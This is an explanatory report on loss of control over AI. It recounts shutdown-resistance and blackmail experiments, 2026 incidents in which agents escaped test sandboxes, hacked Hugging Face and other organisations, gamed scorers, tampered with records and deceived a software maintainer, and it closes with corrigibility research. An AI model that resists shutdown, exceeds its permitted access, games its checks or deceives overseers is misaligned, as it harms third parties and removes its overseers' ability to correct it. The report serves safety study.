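A drone that has a reason to ignore its recall signal may not be able to, and a dispatcher who understands its radio better than it does can probably bring it home. Many people expect humans to lose that kind of advantage. They argue that once machines are far better than people at planning, persuading and inventing, any machine that resists will win, and people will keep only as much control as the machines allow.

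### Gorillas and conquistadors

Campanella (2024) gives the usual comparison, between humans and gorillas. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage. The two species share almost 98 per cent of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". The NZ Herald quotes him saying that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

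Some critics argue that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. By the critics' reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but that does not protect chimpanzees from human power.

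That seems right, but the comparison has a different weakness. Gorillas never controlled people, so they could not lose control of them. They didn't choose what the first humans would want, test them, or keep the option of returning to an earlier version. Their fate is evidence of what a large gap in ability can do to a weaker party that had no part in making the stronger one. AI developers do shape the systems they make, though they may do it badly.

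Another common analogy is the Spanish conquest of the Americas. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured the ruler of an Inca empire of millions, which disease and civil war had already weakened. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztecs with the help of local peoples who hated them. An AI with few resources of its own might similarly exploit human quarrels and seize a few important positions.

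But the Spaniards defeated the Incas through steel, horses, allies and luck, not greater intelligence, so these cases are about differences in power. Worryingly, this means a machine might not need exceptional intelligence to escape control. The sample is also biased towards successful conquests. Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and most of the colonies that European states held in 1914 have since become independent. Unlike gorillas, though, colonised peoples could learn their rulers' methods and buy the same rifles.

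AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) does without the analogies:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give them most decisions where competence matters.
3. AI systems will also be able to take decisions that nobody gave them, because they will be good at manipulating situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
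5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, which is that owning vastly superior software doesn't generally disempower people, even when the software makes many decisions in carrying out their wishes. Russell dismisses a cruder version of this argument, about calculators, and a calculator is indeed too narrow to be much evidence about a general AI. Still, the fourth step looks wrong as it stands. Chin and colleagues' delivery company controls its deliveries without deciding how its drivers drive. People could likewise leave millions of decisions to machines and keep the few that matter most. The third step is therefore the important one, because a machine that can take over decisions nobody gave it might take over those few as well.

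### Predicting who wins

Sceptics often ask how a machine would escape human control, and the details are hard to give. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. According to Adler's review, the book distinguishes "hard calls", such as the path of each molecule in a melting ice cube, from "easy calls", such as the fact that the cube will melt.

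The Stockfish example is a good reason to think that someone can expect an AI to escape without being able to describe how. But Stockfish's skill is only part of why its win is easy to predict. It also plays to win, only one side can win, and both sides start with equal pieces. If Stockfish began without its queen, a grandmaster would expect to beat it. Its owner can also shut the laptop, because its moves don't affect the power supply.

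Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably say that a superintelligence could interfere with attempts to cut its power. If so, the outcome depends on how much influence and how many resources it starts with, and how quickly it can gain more. Even an AI that would escape if left alone could be contained if people intervened in time.

### Mothers, surgeons and managers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said at a conference in August 2025 that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*). He expects capable AI agents to try to survive and gain control, so he wants developers to build machines that care about people as a mother cares about her baby.

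A baby can get fed by crying, but its mother decides what it eats, when it sleeps and whether it has an operation, and it cannot correct her if she is wrong. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". His proposal gives up control of the machine in the hope of keeping what people care about. That may be sensible if control is doomed anyway, but the baby is then an example of good care, not of control. Unlike babies, people with AI mothers would also never outgrow their dependence. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* calls the result infantilising and adds that engineers are very far from being able to hit such a target precisely.

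Hinton's "only" is also too strong. A patient directs a surgeon who knows far more about the operation, voters can dismiss a finance minister whose budget they couldn't have written, and shareholders who have never run a factory can replace the manager who runs one. Hinton could answer that surgeons aren't much more intelligent than their patients. Whether these examples apply to AI depends on what keeps the arrangements working and whether it would also work on a machine.

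Law is part of how less capable people keep control of more capable ones. A surgeon who cheats patients may lose her licence or go to prison, but only because the state is stronger than she is. Courts can put the same pressure on companies that own AI systems while those companies can control the systems, but a court order would have no effect on a machine that nobody can switch off.

Rivals also help the less capable party keep control. A patient can ask another surgeon for a second opinion, and an opposition party has good reason to look for flaws in the government's budget. People could similarly use one AI to check another. However, MIT Sloan quotes Hinton as saying that when one copy of a model learns something, all the others know it. Copies of one model would make poor rivals because they would probably share its blind spots and might easily cooperate. Models from competing companies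 look more promising, though people can't assume they would report each other.

Managers also need their owners' money, and ministers need votes. AI systems similarly still need people to supply their electricity and chips and to repair their data centres. This dependence may be the strongest basis for human control at present, but it weakens as machines learn to do those jobs.

Similar ability is the support that carries over worst to AI. Shareholders can hire auditors as clever as the managers, and a patient can follow a surgeon's reasons if she explains them slowly. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher quoted by AI Impacts, illustrates the lack of similar ability with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult allies, so he can't tell from interviews, trials or references which applicants have his interests at heart and which merely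 know how to seem reasonable. With one honest, competent guardian, he would be in much the same position as any other rich child. People overseeing a superintelligence would need such a guardian, but it would probably have to be another AI, and they would have the same trouble choosing it.

Even between people of similar ability, these arrangements sometimes fail. In the eighteenth century, the directors of the East India Company in London had more legal authority and money than their officers in India, but could not stop them from making private fortunes and starting wars, partly because letters took months to arrive. Human experts at least retire and die, which gives their employers a regular chance to replace them, but a machine need not do either.

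### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that power is what matters and that comparing intelligence is a distraction. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have roughly the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, and they doubt that it is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who are using it.

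Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared sequence into two steps. In their account, growing capability first gives AI systems power, and that power then leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make powerful systems harmless through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it. They recommend methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving a system only the access it needs for its task, cutting it off automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, auditing it, and making its actions reversible.

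The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence within years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper compares doubts about "intelligence" to doubts about size. There may be no answer to whether a long, thin snake is larger than a man, but a jumbo jet certainly is. This argument successfully defends the word "intelligence", but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and still say that a system is dangerous because of its access, not its cleverness.

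In its other, more damaging reply, the group agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human level, but doubts that they would hold against something far more capable. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. Someone clever and hostile enough will find a way to get access that nobody meant to give. On this view, the first step can't be blocked for long, because ability is itself a way of getting power.

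Persuasion is a good test of that, since a system with no power could gain some by talking to people who have it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, researched them for about eight paid hours, and could win bonuses. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The debaters shifted these ratings by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations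 for Save the Children.

These results count against the idea that human persuaders are already close to the limit, but they don't settle the prediction. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and they often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier test. Nobody in these experiments was persuaded to do something like give up a password. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that much of the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its messages. When they limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent about a minute and a half apart, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. This fairly crude restriction removed the gap, at least for the models they tested, but someone has to be in a position to impose it.

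Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about forecasting world events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, cautions that such wins resemble exhibition results more than strict head-to-head contests.

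AI forecasters matching the best people would fit the prediction, so the question is whether AI will now pull well ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the probability at about 70 per cent, but allows that chance events may keep everyone near the present level. A machine planning to gain power would mostly need to predict the results of its possible actions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that experts still rated the systems below the best people.

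In their essay, which leaves out military AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control for some decades if progress turns out as they expect. They don't claim that people can keep control indefinitely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they see no need to look further ahead than the world they describe.

### Does a lasting risk have to end in failure?

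Suppose people can control very capable machines for now, at a small risk each year. Whether control must fail eventually, and how long that is likely to take, depends heavily on how the risk changes:

| Risk in each year | Failure within 10 years | Failure within 100 years | Failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 9.6% | 63% | certain |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 2.9% | 5.1% | certain |
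| 1%, then half as much every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the middle row, the risk falls so slowly that its sum over time is infinite, so control is certain to fail eventually. But the chance of failure reaches one half only after about 10³⁰ years, long after the stars have gone out, so eventual failure can be certain and still not matter in practice. The risk could also rise as machines improve. If it started at 1 per cent and doubled every year, failure would be more likely than not within six years.

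A 1 per cent risk this year may not accumulate over time. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, the outcome was already determined, and better measurements removed the uncertainty. They think nuclear war is different because more observation probably won't remove the uncertainty about whether it will happen.

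Suppose there is a one in ten chance that advanced machines are hard to control, and that control has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year if they are and no chance if they aren't. The risk in the first year is 1 per cent, but the chance that control ever fails is 10 per cent, not the 100 per cent that a constant annual risk of 1 per cent would imply. After ten years without a failure, the chance that the machines are hard to control has fallen to under 4 per cent.

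The AI Futures Project objects that the distinction is incoherent, since someone who knew everything would put either risk at 0 or 100 per cent. It adds that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. That may be a good reason not to ignore the asteroid kind of risk, but the arithmetic depends only on the fact that risks in different years can have a common cause. A better objection is that ten years without incident are reassuring only about machines like those already in use. If each generation is much more capable than the last, this evidence becomes less relevant each time a new generation arrives.

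It also matters whether people can recover. Suppose control fails with a probability of 1 per cent in any year, and once it has failed, people have an even chance of regaining it each year. Failure is still certain to happen eventually, but in the long run people are out of control only about 2 per cent of the time:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 0.02

If one failure in twenty is permanent, the risk of a permanent loss is 0.05 per cent a year and about 5 per cent over a century, though it still approaches certainty over unlimited time.

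Someone who says that permanent loss is inevitable therefore has to show that the yearly risk of an irreversible failure won't fall fast enough, whatever people learn. A gap in ability doesn't establish this by itself, though a growing gap would make it much more plausible. Someone who thinks control can last indefinitely has to show more than a low risk, since even 0.01 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over ten thousand years. They have to show that the risk keeps falling while the machines keep improving, or that people could always undo a failure. Administrators could remove Morris's program from their computers because it did nothing clever to stop them, but a system more capable than the administrators might prevent its own removal.

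## What have AI systems done when given limits or told to stop?

Researchers have tested whether language models accept being switched off or replaced. In 2026, AI agents several times broke out of the limits their operators had meant to set, affecting real companies and people. But nobody has yet had to remove a system more capable than its administrators.

### Experiments with shutdown and replacement

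Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, ran the best-known shutdown test in 2025. It gave language models simple arithmetic problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. In one version, it also told the models to allow the shutdown. In results published that May, OpenAI's Codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs despite this instruction, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed it every time. Palisade later tried more models and wordings, and in the worst case a model interfered in 97 per cent of runs.

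Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the models resisted shutdown because their instructions conflicted. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but they hadn't been told which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade replied that some models in its own tests still interfered with shutdown after a clear instruction, though generally less often.

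The objection gives good reason to doubt that these models want to survive. A model that stops resisting once someone clarifies which instruction takes priority was probably just trying to finish its arithmetic problems. The objection is less reassuring about control, because people often give conflicting instructions. The result also fits the earlier worry about a drone whose developers reward deliveries and seldom test the recall button. Surprisingly, Palisade found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

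Also in 2025, Anthropic tested how 16 models from several developers would respond to being replaced. It gave each model the job of handling email at an invented company. The model learned from the emails that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

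Anthropic admitted that the scenario was contrived. It had put the compromising email in front of the model and left it few other ways to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 also seems to have behaved differently when it suspected a test. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. This difference suggests that a model may behave well in tests partly because it is being tested, which is a reason not to dismiss the experiment as artificial.

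By the summer of 2026 there were also cases that nobody had staged to see whether a model would misbehave.

### How bad, and how hard to stop?

Calling each of these cases a "loss of control" would put a deleted file in the same category as the end of the world. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, separates them by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the event is to interrupt, which includes both preventing the AI from doing further damage and halting any harmful process it has already started. The paper compares interruption to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, so repairing damage already done doesn't count.

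They then distinguish three degrees:

- a deviation does some harm but is easy to contain;
- a bounded loss of control does great harm and is difficult to contain, though possible;
- a strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as can be, as with human extinction.

They put the line between a deviation and a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. In 2011 the US government used a threshold of $1 billion to decide when a cyberattack on data was a national-level event, and they adjusted the figure for inflation. Their scale runs from 0 to 100:

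score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

An event that costs $10 million scores 47, one that costs $1.4 billion scores 62, and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. Doubling the cost adds about two points.

Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios of losing control in 130 works, and 12 were concrete enough for their cost to be estimated. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion. They infer that "loss of control" doesn't cover smaller events, including everything AI systems had done by 2025. One of those systems had deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing, and another had bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The inference is a little shaky, because people who write scenarios for policymakers have no reason to imagine one that does little damage. But it is useful to distinguish the small events from the large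 ones, whatever the small ones are called.

A bigger problem is that they use the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of their graph. They think the two are roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted, but the two can differ. The runaway drone that flies out to sea is very persistent but hardly severe, and a program that wipes out a bank's records in one second and then stops would be the reverse. Persistence seems more informative for judging whether people can keep control, so it is worth grading the events of 2026 on each measure separately.

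### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task requires an agent to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that using any other flaw would count as failure, and OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless began to exchange messages on a board they had improvised. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already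 on sale.

Most of these agents were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. METR adds that many ExploitGym tasks can't be done in the intended way. The agents therefore looked for ways to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how the test was scored.

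They gained nothing by it, because they had worked out their flags days earlier and could have got full marks by submitting them. They had read that a scorer would check whether they had used the right flaw, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

The agents' recorded reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task, and some as unethical, but they mostly joined in anyway. METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. One agent stopped because it judged that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on, even though the other agent had no authority to give it.

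Other agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." OpenAI also says that some agents tried to stop the transfer of private data.

#### The damage

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and made it public on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and broke into one other outside service. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

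Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. When its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse records of the attack, the models' safety filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff instead used a freely downloadable model on their own computers. None of these reports gives a total cost, but the damage they describe looks very far below $1.4 billion.

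#### How long it took to notice

Judged by severity, this was a deviation, but it persisted for weeks. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, which OpenAI had meant to keep them off, and around that time an internal team saw some of what was happening. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving one another messages, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

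On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded and crashed a shared internal service. OpenAI then opened a security incident, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new board and were back on the internet. The main attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face a day later, ten weeks after the first message.

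Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This is close to what Wiener feared in 1960, though speed was only part of the problem. OpenAI could have stopped those runs on any day from May onwards, but the people who could have done so didn't know they had a reason to.

#### How it ended

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process terminated them but couldn't identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. That day OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs, and it later restricted access to the research model.

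People stopped the agents by ending their runs and cancelling their access, so the episode is little evidence of whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop. In METR's excerpts, agents that found they were locked out of Hugging Face mostly blamed a fault and decided to wait, or told the other agents that the route was closed.

The agents also did not put their own survival first. Some asked others to carry out experiments that would probably ruin or end the runs of those who did them, so that the rest could learn from the results. Several agreed, including one with a very large budget of work left. Most of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances of a pass, so they had little to lose. This is roughly what the thesis of instrumental convergence would suggest, since ending a run served the goal better here than continuing it. The agents also sought credentials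 and access, which OpenAI describes as useful to the group for many purposes, and this fits the thesis too.

Whether all this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Stix and colleagues quote two official ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI failed to direct its agents reliably, though it could still shut them down. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", but OpenAI had a clear path once it looked for one.

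#### What the investigators could see

METR's report is valuable but covers only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR to analyse only the week from 7 to 13 July. That excluded the earlier episodes in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. A commenter on the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objects to these terms and wants companies to allow the kind of access that crash investigators get.

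Three people spent six days on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them nearly a million words long or longer. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that it made errors and judged the agents in the transcripts too charitably, and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR thinks independent investigators should ask, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That is perhaps the most important question on the list for understanding loss of control, but this investigation did not cover it.

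### Anthropic's disclosure and the British tests

Other cases came to light within weeks. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. It dated the earliest breach to April and, if that is right, at least one breach stayed out of public view for about three months. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

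The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident during a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined, but that is too few runs to conclude that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and messages that later agents found and used.

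In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent keeping up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being told to deceive.

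The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and they ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. On both of Stix and colleagues' measures this was clearly a deviation, though much briefer than OpenAI's. AISI noted that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this had depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

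These agents also had fewer limits. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that the exercise couldn't be solved within the rules, but agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve it. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were writing to real people.

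The accidental breaches are in one way better evidence than the staged experiments, because nobody wrote a script that led the models to them. But they happened under unusual conditions, in hacking tests with weakened safeguards and often impossible tasks, so they are little help in estimating how often an agent that books flights will breach its limits.

### Evidence of compliance

Most agents in most tests kept to their limits. In AISI's exercise, 112 of the 122 runs went as intended. Tens of thousands of agents attempted ExploitGym tasks in July, and METR counts about 1,200 on the message board. Nobody knows how many of the others would have joined if they had come across it.

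After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the standing instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI had not applied these protections to its internal tests.

A hundredfold reduction is a great deal, but it is a rate for each agent, and it took only one agent to start the board. Three hours after its first message, METR counts 53 agents and 1,188 messages. Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something like this, and that a company launches 20,000 of them. The chance that at least one does so is

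1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If the chance for each agent is a hundred times smaller, the chance for the whole launch drops to 2 per cent, but over a hundred such launches it rises back to about 86 per cent. Companies that run more agents every month need the chance per agent to keep falling, or to notice quickly when one agent triggers the others.

OpenAI says that it could now do the latter. It has AI monitors that read the reasoning an agent writes before acting, but it had not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring, and monitors tend to do well on cases their designers have learned from.

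### How developers and official bodies judge the risk

OpenAI calls the July events a "warning shot". It says its models are reaching a level of capability that could allow a real loss of control, which implies that it doesn't think the July events were one. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, also calls the attack a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last we get. AISI says the behaviour it saw was possible, sustained and new, but it won't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

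The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for some thirty governments, was calmer in February 2026. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control in its demanding sense, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working unattended. The July events don't refute this, since people did regain control, but they do show that a judgment about current systems can soon be out of date.

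Stix and colleagues go further than any of these. They think it very likely that society will at some point face a threat of bounded or strict loss of control, because systems with enough access and ability could do great damage through a malfunction, even if their goals were exactly what their makers wanted. They also think people could keep holding off the loss of control itself by restricting what a system can reach, watching it closely and preparing for emergencies. They give no probability that this would succeed.

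### Why people regained control

The agents in July were fairly easy to catch in the end. They brought down the service they were using, which led to the first serious investigation, and they left more than 70,000 messages and files where OpenAI could read them. They also overwrote each other's work and ignored each other's requests to pause. METR found that agents had tampered with records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. In the cases it saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. They made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though it gave them away.

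Each of these weaknesses helped people understand what had happened, and a much more capable system might have none of them. If it had a reason to avoid its operators' attention, it could work quietly, write innocent-looking notes and wait. It is not encouraging that OpenAI took ten weeks to understand agents that were barely hiding from it.

Greater ability might also remove some of the causes. A better model might recognise a broken task sooner, or see that an order from another agent carries no authority. OpenAI says it is now training its models to report impossible tasks and to stop safely. The events of 2026 can't show whether such training would still work in a far more capable system. As far as the investigators could tell, none of the agents was trying to stop its operators from switching it off, so nobody has yet had to regain control from an agent that was resisting shutdown.

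## Can a system act on its own and still accept correction?

If engineers can build systems that work unattended and still let people correct them, escape is not inevitable, even if those systems are far more capable than people. People would not need to overpower a system that had no reason to resist. As of late 2026, researchers have several partial designs for such a system, all with known flaws.

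Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with outside correction. They require at least four things of it:

- it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- it doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
- it tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault;
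- it preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

A system can meet all four and still have a great deal of operational autonomy, like the delivery drone that plans its own route but turns back when recalled. It also doesn't have to obey everyone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, separates corrigible agents, which defer to legitimate authority, from submissive ones, which follow any instruction, even a malicious one. The review describes it as an unsolved problem to build an agent that defers to the right people and still refuses misuse.

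### Why rewards and penalties go wrong

The obvious way to make a drone accept recall is to reward it for obeying. Suppose it expects to earn 10 points by finishing its round, thinks there is an even chance of a recall, and gets c points if it obeys one. For 1 point it can jam its receiver, so that no recall gets through. For 1 point it can also fly so erratically that the dispatcher is certain to recall it. Its options are then worth:

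- leaving the receiver alone: 5 + c/2
- jamming it: 9
- provoking a recall: c − 1

If c is below 8, the drone does best by jamming. If c is above 12, it does best by frightening the dispatcher. Between those values, it leaves the decision to her. A cleverer drone would probably find tricks that lose it fewer points, and if each lost it 0.1 points, the safe range would shrink to between 9.8 and 10.2. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both failures. They also point out that the right reward changes as a machine works, because its prospects change. If the drone picks up valuable extra parcels, a reward that was high enough before may become too low.

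In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building an AI whose final goal is to shut down, and which does useful work as a means to that end. If it became able to escape its makers' control, it would use that ability to switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a machine might deliberately do harm to make people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. An AI that threatens people to get itself shut down does seem easier to deal with than one that threatens them to stay on, but people would still have to work with a machine that might gain from alarming them.

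Penalties for blocking the button or deceiving the programmers have a different flaw. The machine still gains by keeping its programmers uninformed, so it has a reason to search for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a bread-burning toaster by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They want a design that never searches for such loopholes.

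The most careful reward scheme that "Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) examines is its own variation on a technique of Stuart Armstrong's. When somebody presses the shutdown button, the agent receives the reward it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. Under this scheme, the agent shuts down on command and has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. But it also has no incentive to keep the button useful. If the agent writes software for a building site's heavy machinery, and making the machines halt on a shutdown signal takes even slightly more effort, it will leave that feature out, because the substitute reward makes up for any loss.

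It also has a strange incentive to gamble. Say the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects to earn 5. Now say it can build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent's expected earnings, given an unpressed button, would be 10. It would receive that amount as compensation when the button is pressed, so it would get 10 on tails too. It therefore builds the arm. A powerful agent like this might take wild risks and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost.

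### The off-switch game

A machine might also accept shutdown because it thinks the person at the switch may know better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever its human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

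0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the human always judges correctly, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot does better by leaving its off switch working, as long as the human chooses perfectly and the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. This is true whatever else the robot believes.

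Real people make mistakes. If the human errs at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

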